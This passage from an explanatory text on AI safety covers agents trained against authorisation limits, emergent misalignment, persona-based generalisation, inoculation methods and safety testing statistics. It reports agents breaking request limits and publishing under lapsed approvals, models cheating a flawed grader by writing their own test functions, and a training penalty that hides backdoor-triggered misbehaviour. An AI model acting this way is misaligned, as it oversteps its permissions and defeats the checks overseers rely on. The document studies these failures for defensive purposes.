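To study the conflict between reward and authorisation, Shen chose restricted tasks that meet two conditions. Let T be every course of action that the software makes possible, C the courses that respect the authorisation, and V(τ) the value of course τ, measured from a fixed baseline. First, some course in C must achieve the basic goal with V(τ) ≥ 0, so the agent never has to break a rule to succeed. Second, breaking a rule must pay:

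max V(τ) over C < max V(τ) over T outside C.

The best violation therefore scores higher than any compliant course of action. Shen verified this for each task by running a violating course through the agent's own tools and comparing its score with the highest possible score for a compliant one.

One version of the agent trained on the task reward alone. Another received the same reward minus a fixed penalty λ if it had broken a rule at any point, even if it put things right afterwards. The penalty makes compliance the best strategy only if

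λ > V_s\* − V_c\*,

where V_s\* is the value of the best violation and V_c\* that of the best compliant course. If these are 1.0 and 0.7, λ must exceed 0.3. Shen set it to 1. The earlier penalty for opening a tank without approval had to meet the same requirement.

Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and tested it on 24 pairs of tasks, with two attempts at each task. In the table, a work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

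| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Lower limit: work done | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Higher limit: used the extra allowance without a violation | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Higher limit: work done | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent more productive but much less trustworthy. Measuring only the work would have shown an improvement on both twins. Adding the penalty made the agent better than the untrained model at both working and complying. It did about 3% less authorised work than the agent trained on the task reward alone, which seems a small loss. In one pair of tasks, the agent trained with the penalty sent 9 requests under the lower limit and 17 under the higher one, with no violations in either task.

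In a separate run without the penalty, violations increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the agent still committed reward-increasing violations in 97.9% of its attempts at restricted tasks. The order of training also matters, because adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules helped only partly. In one comparison, agents trained further with the penalty broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for those trained further without it. Designers should therefore include the penalty from the start.

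The agent that had the penalty from the start also mostly obeyed some limits it had not seen in training. When Shen changed the number of permitted requests and the wording of the rule, this agent committed a profitable violation in 1 of 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the agent trained on the task reward alone. When each account had its own limit instead of sharing one total, it broke a rule in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 33 for the untrained model and 78 for the agent trained on the task reward alone.

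### When an approval lapses during the task

The resource limits stayed fixed throughout each task, but an approval can also lapse while an agent is working, just as someone can refill a tank while the robot crosses the yard. Shen tested the same agents, without further training, on tasks where an approval could lapse partway through.

In one task, an agent needs a current test report and an approval to publish a file for a sensor system. After the file passes its test, the owner changes the testing rule and replaces the terms of the agent's approval. The file is still correct, but the old approval no longer applies. The agent trained only on the task reward publishes the file under the old approval. The agent trained with the penalty repeats the test under the new rule and obtains a new approval before publishing. A test that examined only the published file would find no difference between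 the two agents.

The table shows how often each agent finished larger sets of such tasks without breaking a rule. Shen gives no figure for the untrained model in the last row.

| What changes during the task | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence and approval required | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, plus permission to use an outside service | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
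| The approval itself creates new duties | – | 27.1% | 62.5% |

In the first row, an agent that had practised only on resource limits also became better at keeping its evidence and approvals current. It scored about 22 percentage points higher than the untrained model. Comparing its 89.1% with the 53.1% for training on the task reward alone overstates the benefit, because that training had made the agent worse.

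The gain was smaller when permissions and evidence rules changed together, and the agent still broke a rule in 28 of 64 attempts. In the last row, the reply that grants an approval also changes the conditions for publishing, so an agent that treats it as a simple yes will publish too soon. The agent trained with the penalty made this mistake less often, but it still broke a rule in 18 of 48 attempts.

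The agent's performance also depended on the setting. Shen rewrote the changing-evidence task for four kinds of business, keeping the underlying rules the same. The agent with the penalty finished without a violation in 42 of 48 attempts in a warehouse setting, but in only 22 of 48 in public services. If a change of vocabulary can have this much effect, good results at one site are weak evidence that the agent will do well at another.

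Caution also transferred less well in the other direction. Shen trained another pair of agents, one with the penalty and one without, to repair files and report test results, then gave them new tasks with limited resources. The agent trained with the penalty broke a rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the untrained model, while the agent trained without it broke a rule in 46.

It isn't clear how these results apply to larger models. Shen suggests stronger models may behave more safely at first but could also learn subtler violations, and has not tested either possibility. The tasks were easier than many real ones because the instructions always stated the relevant rules.

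The penalty also depends on a complete record of violations. Shen's simulated tasks keep one automatically, but on an industrial site, designers would need reliable records of fill levels, orders, tasks and where every drain leads. If the drain's destination were missing, the robot would receive no penalty for opening the river valve. Even with perfect records, the trained agent exceeded the lower request limit in 4 of 48 attempts, or 8.3%. The earlier cost rule allowed the robot to open a valve without asking only when the chance of a mistake was below 0.01%. For the drain valve, this training could reduce the number of bad requests that reach the checking program, which would still have to block the rest.

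## Keeping behaviour learned in one context out of others in language models

After OpenAI released its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to a reward that applied in only one context. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, and the Nerdy option instructed the model to be playful. OpenAI rewarded this style during training, and the reward turned out to favour metaphors with creatures in them. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

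The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit still spread beyond that personality, as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Equal proportional rises can still leave very different levels. For example, the share of answers mentioning goblins could triple from 10% to 30% with the Nerdy instructions and from 0.1% to 0.3% without them.

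A language model uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in every context. A personality is usually a system prompt, text that the developer places before the user's message. Training that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt therefore changes parameters that the model also uses after every other prompt. The model could in principle learn to mention goblins only after the Nerdy prompt. But the reward never scored goblins under other prompts, so it did not favour that rule over a general habit of mentioning goblins.

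Training on the model's own outputs probably spread the habit further. Some rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become habits too. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool.

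Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

These models have mis-generalised, like the game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, that a general tendency to misbehave may fit the fine-tuning examples with less error than a rule limited to insecure code, and may also be more stable.

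### Why some prompts contain a behaviour and others don't

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, try to explain why some behaviours stay with the prompt under which a model learned them and others spread. They propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this persona influences its behaviour under every other prompt. In their account, a behaviour spreads when it is trained under a prompt close to the default, because the training changes this shared persona, but mostly stays put when the prompt is very different, because the training mostly changes a persona specific to that prompt.

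An experiment motivated the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. When they added a system prompt that told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, although the original model had accepted none.

To measure how closely a behaviour stays with its training prompt s, they define narrowness as

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(s′; s) over other prompts s′,

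where B(s′; s) is how often a model trained under s shows the behaviour under s′. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. For example, after Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Its narrowness was 16.6 percentage points. A low figure means that a behaviour spread only if the model learned it well in the first place.

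Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and cheating on coding tests. Before each fine-tuning run, they measured how far the training prompt was from the default prompt. They ran the base model on 10,000 pieces of web text under each of these two prompts, averaged its internal activations for each, and computed the cosine distance between the averages (one minus the cosine of the angle between them).

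The further a prompt was from the default persona, the narrower the behaviour tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation between prompts in the first model and a third in the second. Distance is useful for ranking prompts, but the researchers warn against using it to predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread.

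To test whether distance affects narrowness or only correlates with it, the researchers also changed the distance directly. They trained a model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a playful prompt as it would with no system prompt, which moved the playful prompt closer to the default. When the model then learned to cheat under the playful prompt, narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, meaning that cheating was about as common under other prompts. Narrowness fell in all nine conditions they tested.

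This is good evidence that the distance matters, but one control suggests that something else does too. Making two unrelated personas more alike barely changed the playful prompt's distance from the default (0.0211 instead of 0.0221), but the narrowness of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) still fell from 26.0 to 16.9 points.

Earlier training can also make a learned behaviour spread more widely across contexts. When a model first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt and then learned it again under other prompts, average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. The first stage also lowered the narrowness of a different behaviour, sycophancy, from 20.7 to 7.4.

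This might help explain ChatGPT's goblin habit. The playful prompt in these experiments was the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the goblin habit learned under it stayed mostly confined to it, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. ChatGPT's habits may spread more easily because it goes through many stages of training and learns from its own earlier outputs. The two studies also measured spread differently. In the invented example where goblins tripled everywhere, narrowness would be 29.7 points, which looks like containment even though the habit grew just as fast outside the Nerdy personality.

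### Holding the default persona in place

If changes to the default persona spread a behaviour, a developer can penalise those changes. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. In reinforcement learning, training minimises

L_RL(s) + w × KL(f_θ ‖ f₀ under s₀).

Here L_RL(s) is the usual loss under the training prompt s, and s₀ is the default context with no system prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities f_θ have moved from the original model's f₀, and is zero if they are identical. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

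One experiment tested the method by training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error, even if the solution was wrong. The model was then tested under four system prompts, one of which told it not to cheat. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating under the four prompts |
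|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With a standard KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.3% | 0% |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

After ordinary training, the model cheated in 53.6% of answers even when the prompt told it not to. The standard penalty stopped the cheating, but it also kept the model from learning much. Persona-preserving regularisation stopped nearly all the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy, though that gain was under five percentage points. The test used one small model and one known flaw.

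Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, which is surprising because the penalty applied only when there was no system prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can reward cheating only after a model happens to find a way to do it, and that the penalty made this discovery less likely.

Fine-tuning examples demonstrate a behaviour directly, so a similar penalty limits where the behaviour appears but doesn't remove it. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of cheating, the penalty cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the rate under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 74.2%. A safety test that never used the training prompt would make this model look far better than it was. Someone could also use the penalty to hide bad behaviour. In one experiment, it cut misbehaviour from 49.3% to 4.6% when a secret trigger was absent,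 while the rate with the trigger stayed at about 61%.

All these contexts were fixed system prompts. Nobody has shown that the theory holds for a context that develops over a conversation or comes from a document. A robot usually learns of its supervisor's approval for a job through a conversation or a document, so the method can't yet replace training a model to respect the limits of an approval.

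### Predicting spread from one subject to another

A behaviour can also spread between subjects while the prompt stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers to medical or extreme-sports questions, then measured how often they gave unsafe answers about other subjects, such as do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates roughly followed

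Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. The intercept α and slope β depend on the two subjects but were similar across models and training settings.

Once developers know the line for a pair of subjects, they can roughly estimate a new model's behaviour in one subject from its behaviour in the other. When the researchers predicted results for a model left out of the fit, the typical error for unsafe answers was about 10 percentage points. The rate of unsafe answers also depends heavily on the judging method. On the same 547,156 answers, the main method classed 25.4% as unsafe and an older one 4.3%, although both gave roughly linear relationships.

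Common ways of restraining training barely changed the slope. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on while leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. Neither changed the slope by more than 0.13 in the model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested. Both limit how much a model changes, but neither confines the change to medicine. The model therefore learns less of the unsafe medical behaviour and carries less of it into DIY, which moves it down the same line. Lower learning rates and shorter training have a similar effect.

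*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports better results from short training. Stopping early usually avoided emergent misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. But this failed for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. Medical advice was one of the two subjects behind the unsafe lines, so the two studies don't conflict.

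Choosing which layers to train did change the slope. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models had between 28 and 64. From medical advice to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects tested for unsafe advice.

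A lower slope helps mainly when a model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5. A model that showed the behaviour in 98% of its medical answers would then show it in 78% of its DIY answers after early-layer training and 59% after late-layer training. At 50% in medicine, both would give 31% in DIY, and below that, late-layer training would spread the behaviour more. The data fit this pattern. In pairs of runs with nearly equal rates in the trained subject, training the late layers instead of the early ones lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points. In pairs where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the trained subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

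Nobody knows why depth matters. One possibility is that the features behind broad changes in behaviour are easier to build in some layers than in others. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues added a vector associated with unsafe answers to one layer's activations at a time. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. How easily a behaviour can be triggered at a layer therefore doesn't explain how far training at that layer spreads it.

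The method fails for sycophancy. A model that learned to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that other subjects are effectively the same as the training subject. That seems plausible, because agreeing with a user requires little knowledge of the subject.

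Training only later layers may also limit useful transfer. When researchers trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, the skill carried over less to other kinds of text if they trained only later layers. A designer who used this method on a robot might limit the spread of a good repair technique as well as an unsafe habit.

### Letting one trait spread and not another

Training examples often contain both good and bad traits. An experienced crew's work logs might show excellent ways to free a stuck valve, along with a habit of skipping gas checks. A robot that learns from the logs should use the techniques everywhere without ever skipping the checks. Researchers call this aim selective generalisation.

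Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that developers rarely want to block all generalisation, and that some tests make doing so look better than it is. If the wanted trait is narrow, such as a particular way of answering medical questions, and the unwanted trait is a broad change in behaviour, a method that stops everything from spreading will score well. Their own tests pair a wanted trait with an unwanted one, both of which spread. In one test, the training examples give reckless advice in French about extreme sports, and the model should learn to speak French on every subject without becoming reckless.

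Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait that appears in its training examples. Developers put an instruction requesting the trait before the examples, fine-tune the model, and remove the instruction before deployment. Suppose the examples are reckless answers in French, and the developers want the model to learn only the French. An instruction to be reckless makes such answers more probable from the start, so training needs to change the parameters less to produce them. A common measure of training error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. If the instruction raises p from 1% to 50%, the error falls from 4.6 to 0.7. The instruction doesn't request French, so the model still has to learn to answer in French.

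Preventative steering does the same with a vector instead of words. Developers first record the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. During fine-tuning, they add cv to the activations at one layer, where c sets the strength. They stop adding the vector at deployment.

To make an inoculation adapter, developers train a small set of extra parameters on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter to the model, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed examples. They then discard the first adapter and deploy the model with the second. Riché and colleagues also tried versions with trained gates that control how strongly the first adapter is applied to each piece of text.

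Concept ablation removes the trait during training instead of supplying it. Developers find a few directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation vector h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are those directions, so the model has to learn the task without them. They stop removing the directions at deployment.

While the model trains on the task, KL regularisation penalises any change in its answers to neutral examples that show neither trait. Developers do not need to describe the unwanted trait. The penalty is similar to the one that preserves the default persona, but it applies to unrelated text.

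Gradient routing controls which parts of a model learn each trait. A gradient is the set of parameter changes that would reduce the model's error on an example, and *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks gradients to limit which parameters each kind of data can change. Developers flag the examples that show the unwanted trait, confine the updates from those examples to a separate set of parameters, and delete those parameters before deployment.

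*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models that could cheat for reward. In its small test environments, the deployed models didn't cheat even when training used 16 routed samples for every "safe" sample, meaning one known to offer no way to cheat. Penalties for cheating did not eliminate it in five of these environments, even when half the samples were safe. However, the safe samples may account for some of the improvement at the intended task.

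### A comparison over nine setups

In June 2026, Riché and colleagues compared all of these methods except gradient routing on nine combinations of models and traits, measuring how much of the wanted trait the model kept and how much of the unwanted trait it showed. On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. One gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. Another kept about as much of the wanted trait as unprotected fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted trait about as much as preventative steering.

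These averages favour the adapters, but the confidence intervals are wide and the results varied greatly between setups. The researchers say they can't draw firm conclusions beyond the nine setups they tested. However, the comparison gave the older methods some advantages. In four setups, for example, it counted only the best of three versions of inoculation prompting and of preventative steering, while the basic adapter had one version.

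KL regularisation did worst overall, even with the best of three penalty strengths in each setup. Its relative, persona-preserving regularisation, had prevented cheating so well probably because the wanted trait was different. A penalty on neutral text directly discourages a model from answering every question in French, but writing more correct programs may require much less change in the model's default behaviour.

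Inoculation prompting works only if an instruction can bring out the unwanted trait before training. The model may refuse the instruction or not yet be able to follow it. Three of the setups tested such cases, including one where the unwanted trait was writing in a cipher the model didn't know. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these setups, while the adapters did well in all three.

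Two results for inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning can also both be right despite looking contradictory, because they concern different behaviour. Riché and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic researchers that it reduced emergent misalignment, the other bad behaviour that cheating can lead to, by 75–90% in the training of production models. Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself in the flawed-grader test and found that inoculation prompting still left it at 23–45% and lost the gain in accuracy. Someone who wants correct programs needs to prevent both the cheating and the behaviour it leads to.

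### When the trait returns under related prompts

A model can learn to connect an unwanted trait with the instruction that accompanied it in training, and removing the instruction doesn't remove the connection. In three setups, Riché and colleagues found that inoculation prompting left the trait connected to related prompts, including some that meant the opposite of the original instruction. The basic adapter added no such connections in these tests, and the gated versions added fewer and weaker ones than inoculation prompting. An automated search found no harmful prompts that worked on the adapter models but not on the original ones, though such a search can miss some.

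Other common remedies can also leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt resembled the coding examples. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations didn't fully remove this conditional misalignment. With inoculation prompting, training a model on its own outputs or on examples with written-out reasoning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

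Developers can't find all the risky prompts by looking for similar wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal state they produced in a model just before it answered. The closer that state was to the one in training, the more strongly the trait returned. Similarity of internal state predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The finding is only a correlation, from two behaviours in two sizes of one model, but developers could use such a measure to decide which prompts to test first.

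A few clean examples can weaken the unwanted connection. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) put varied, harmless prompts on examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and kept the inoculation instruction on the rest. These clean examples were 5% of the data, repeated to make up 25% of training. The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six setups, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait than with plain inoculation prompting.

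Misclassifying a mixed example as clean let more of the unwanted trait through, but the opposite mistake made little difference. When sorting the crew's logs, it is therefore safer to put any doubtful entry with the mixed ones.

This still leaves the original instruction as a way to bring the trait back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the instruction during fine-tuning with a new token (a unit of text) that users can't type. They add the token to the model's vocabulary, train it to stand for the unwanted trait using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, and delete it before deployment. In one test of reckless sports advice, a model trained with clean examples and an ordinary instruction gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when testers typed the instruction. With the token, the rate was 0.1%.

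However, the trait is still in the model and returns if someone puts the token back. The method also lost part of the wanted trait in one of three models, and it failed for sycophancy and harassment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that teaching a model such a token earlier, between its general training and its fine-tuning, let harmless styles such as German or Shakespearean English spread while holding back misalignment, but that plain inoculation prompting still did better overall.

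Africa and Holmes also tested inoculation adapters and gradient routing. In the task with reckless sports advice, the adapter removed the wanted trait, which was adding historical background to answers. This is much worse than one would expect from the June averages. Gradient routing let less of the unwanted trait through than the token did in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model, but it often removed much of the wanted trait too. With gradient routing, one model kept the historical background in only 13% of its answers to sports questions, compared with 89% with the token.

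Developers already face this choice. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Africa and Holmes. For the maintenance robot, deleting the bad habit seems better than hiding it, even if the robot also loses some skill. If an unusual order brought back the crew's habit of skipping gas checks, someone could die, whereas a robot that could no longer free a stuck valve could ask for help. A company that only wants fewer goblins can accept a small chance that they return, and it would lose more by deleting the playful style along with them.

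## What narrower sharing costs in data and testing

The less a robot carries over between situations, the more situations it has to learn and its designers have to test separately. Suppose a site has 40 valve positions, 6 possible tank contents, 3 people who might approve a job and 4 tasks. A robot that shares nothing it learns across these features faces 40 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 2,880 cases. If it shares what it learns across valve positions, 72 cases remain. Each unshared feature multiplies the total by the number of values it can take, which is why the number of questions to a mentor can grow exponentially with the number of features.

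### How many trials each case needs

Suppose the designers want to be 95% confident that the robot makes the wrong decision less than 1% of the time in a given case. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The designers need enough trials that a robot with an error rate of 1% would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

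0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

They therefore need 299 error-free trials. As an approximation, n error-free trials rule out error rates above 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 60 operations without it, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 5%.

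At 300 trials per case, testing all 2,880 cases takes 864,000 trials, and testing 72 takes 21,600. If each trial lasts a minute, continuous testing would take 600 days for 2,880 cases and 15 days for 72.

Testing will probably take more trials than this. A single error raises the requirement for that case from 299 trials to 473, and even a good robot with an error rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 trials. The 95% confidence applies to each case separately, so a robot that erred 1% of the time in every case would pass about 143 of the 2,880 cases by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cases at once, the designers can divide the permitted 5% chance of wrongly passing a case among them. This requires 1,091 error-free trials in each of 2,880 cases, or over 3 million in total, compared with 724 in each of 72 cases, or about 52,000.

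An error rate of 1% is also far too high for a drain valve. Testing to the earlier limit of 0.01% takes roughly 30,000 trials per case, or more than 2 million in total even if the robot shares across position. Few sites could run that many, which is another reason to rely on a checking program for the most dangerous actions.

### Trials that repeat each other

The 300-trial figure assumes that trials are independent, but tests often share a gauge, a day's weather or an operator. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect,

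1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Suppose the designers run 300 trials in 12 daily sessions of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the trials are worth only about 88 independent ones, and an error-free result rules out rates above 3.4% instead of 1%. They would need about 1,020 trials to get back to 1%. The correction is approximate, but even a weak correlation clearly matters. Language-model tests have the same problem when they ask several questions about one passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that some published confidence intervals for reading tests are probably too narrow.

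Designers who share across position should still spread each case's trials over all 40 valves. If the robot always errs at one valve, 300 trials at randomly chosen valves will almost certainly include it, whereas 300 trials at the most convenient valve may never reveal the problem. Spreading the trials is less effective if the robot errs at that valve only 20% of the time. Its average error rate across all 40 valves is then 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error.

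Test results also go out of date when someone changes the robot. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on and when it expires, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. After replacing a gauge, engineers would then repeat only the trials that used the old one, rather than every test of the arm. The proposal seems sensible, but nobody has yet validated it in practice.

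### Partial pooling

Designers don't have to choose between treating sites as identical and learning about each one from nothing. Partial pooling estimates a site's error rate by combining its own data with the average of all sites:

estimate = w × (site's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), where w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of trials at the site, and k is the variance of individual trials within a site divided by the variance of the true rates between sites. The more alike the sites are, the larger k is and the more weight the average gets. If k is 60, the data from a site with 20 trials get a weight of 20/80, or a quarter.

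Partial pooling helps at a new site with little data. By themselves, 20 error-free trials rule out only error rates above about 14%. If the average across sites is 1%, partial pooling gives an estimate of 0.75%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using outside information in this way when an event has not yet occurred. It also warns that deliberately pessimistic figures can backfire in later decisions.

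The danger is that the average can hide an unusually bad site. Suppose 20% of the robot's actions at one site are unsafe, while the average is still 1%. With a quarter of the weight on the site's own data, the estimate is

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%.

If company policy is to stop any robot with an estimated rate above 10%, this one stays in operation. After 180 trials, the site's own data get three-quarters of the weight and the estimate reaches 15.25%, but by then the robot has taken about 36 unsafe actions.

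The formula works well when sites vary modestly around a common average, but a site above a river may be far from that average. For dangerous actions, designers could use the higher of the pooled estimate and the site's own rate. The estimate for the robot in the example would then stay at 20%. Some safe sites would need extra testing after a few unlucky trials, but that is much less harmful than a spill.

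### How many training environments a policy needs

The figure of 2,880 cases assumes that nothing learned in one case helps in another. Neural networks usually carry something over, so designers may need to train them in far fewer cases than they would have to test.

Early experiments with video games found that agents needed a lot of variety in training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It is a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with levels generated by a program. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels got good at the early ones but learned almost nothing that helped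 in a different sequence.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid and reach a goal without entering a lava square. Even with 1,000 training grids, a standard agent sometimes entered the lava on new ones. Two changes significantly reduced these accidents, even with very few training grids. The first was to average the value estimates of an ensemble of nine separately trained networks. The second was to add a blocker, a classifier that learned from accidents in training and rejected actions that looked likely to cause another. With more than 100 training grids, however, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker was too cautious.

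In a simplified CoinRun with 10 to 200 training levels, ensembles of five agents barely reduced accidents. In the grid, the agent enters the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it jumps, cannot change course in the air, and lands in the lava several steps later. OATML, the researchers' Oxford group, suggests that combining several agents' choices may also produce an incoherent series of moves. With 10 training levels, disagreement within the ensemble still helped predict an accident one step ahead, but it helped less further ahead or with more training levels. A warning one step before a spill would come too late for a supervisor to respond.

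More recent work finds that adding new environments helps more than adding data from the same ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a robot's shortfall in new settings fell roughly as a power of the number of training environments or objects. Adding demonstrations without adding environments or objects had no such clear effect. *RLVE* (2025) found that adding training environments consistently improved language models' reasoning in 50 environments reserved for testing. *Agent-World* (2026) built nearly 2,000 environments for training language-model agents. Its agents consistently beat those from earlier environment-building methods on three sets of tool-use tests, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number of environments.

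Data from about a hundred homes may be enough to train a household robot to work in unfamiliar ones. *π0.5* (2025) trained versions of a robot model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, using the same number of samples for each. The 104-location version did chores in unfamiliar mock homes about as well as a version trained on data from those same homes. Both versions were also trained on data from other robots and other tasks, and both did significantly worse without it.

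The kind of variety in the training data matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained the π0.5 model further on 1 to 144 simulated tasks of picking up objects. Their best method raised success by up to 58 percentage points with familiar objects in new rooms and up to 39 points with new objects. In a separate comparison, training with more objects improved on the original model with both new objects and new rooms, while training with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects. The maintenance robot would therefore probably gain more from training on different kinds of valve than on the same valve all over the site.

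Most of these results concern skill, and safe behaviour may need more varied training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight algorithms designed for safety on simulated diabetes treatment. Policies that met the safety requirements in training often violated them with new patients. Adding a shield based on a learned model of the patient increased the time that blood sugar stayed in the target range by 13–14% for the stronger algorithms. Training at a hundred varied sites might make a robot skilful, but its designers would still have to test its safety at each new site.

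### The human labour of labelling catastrophes

Someone also has to tell the robot which actions are unacceptable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how much work this takes. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe, as the researchers had defined it. After about four hours, a classifier trained on those decisions took over the blocking.

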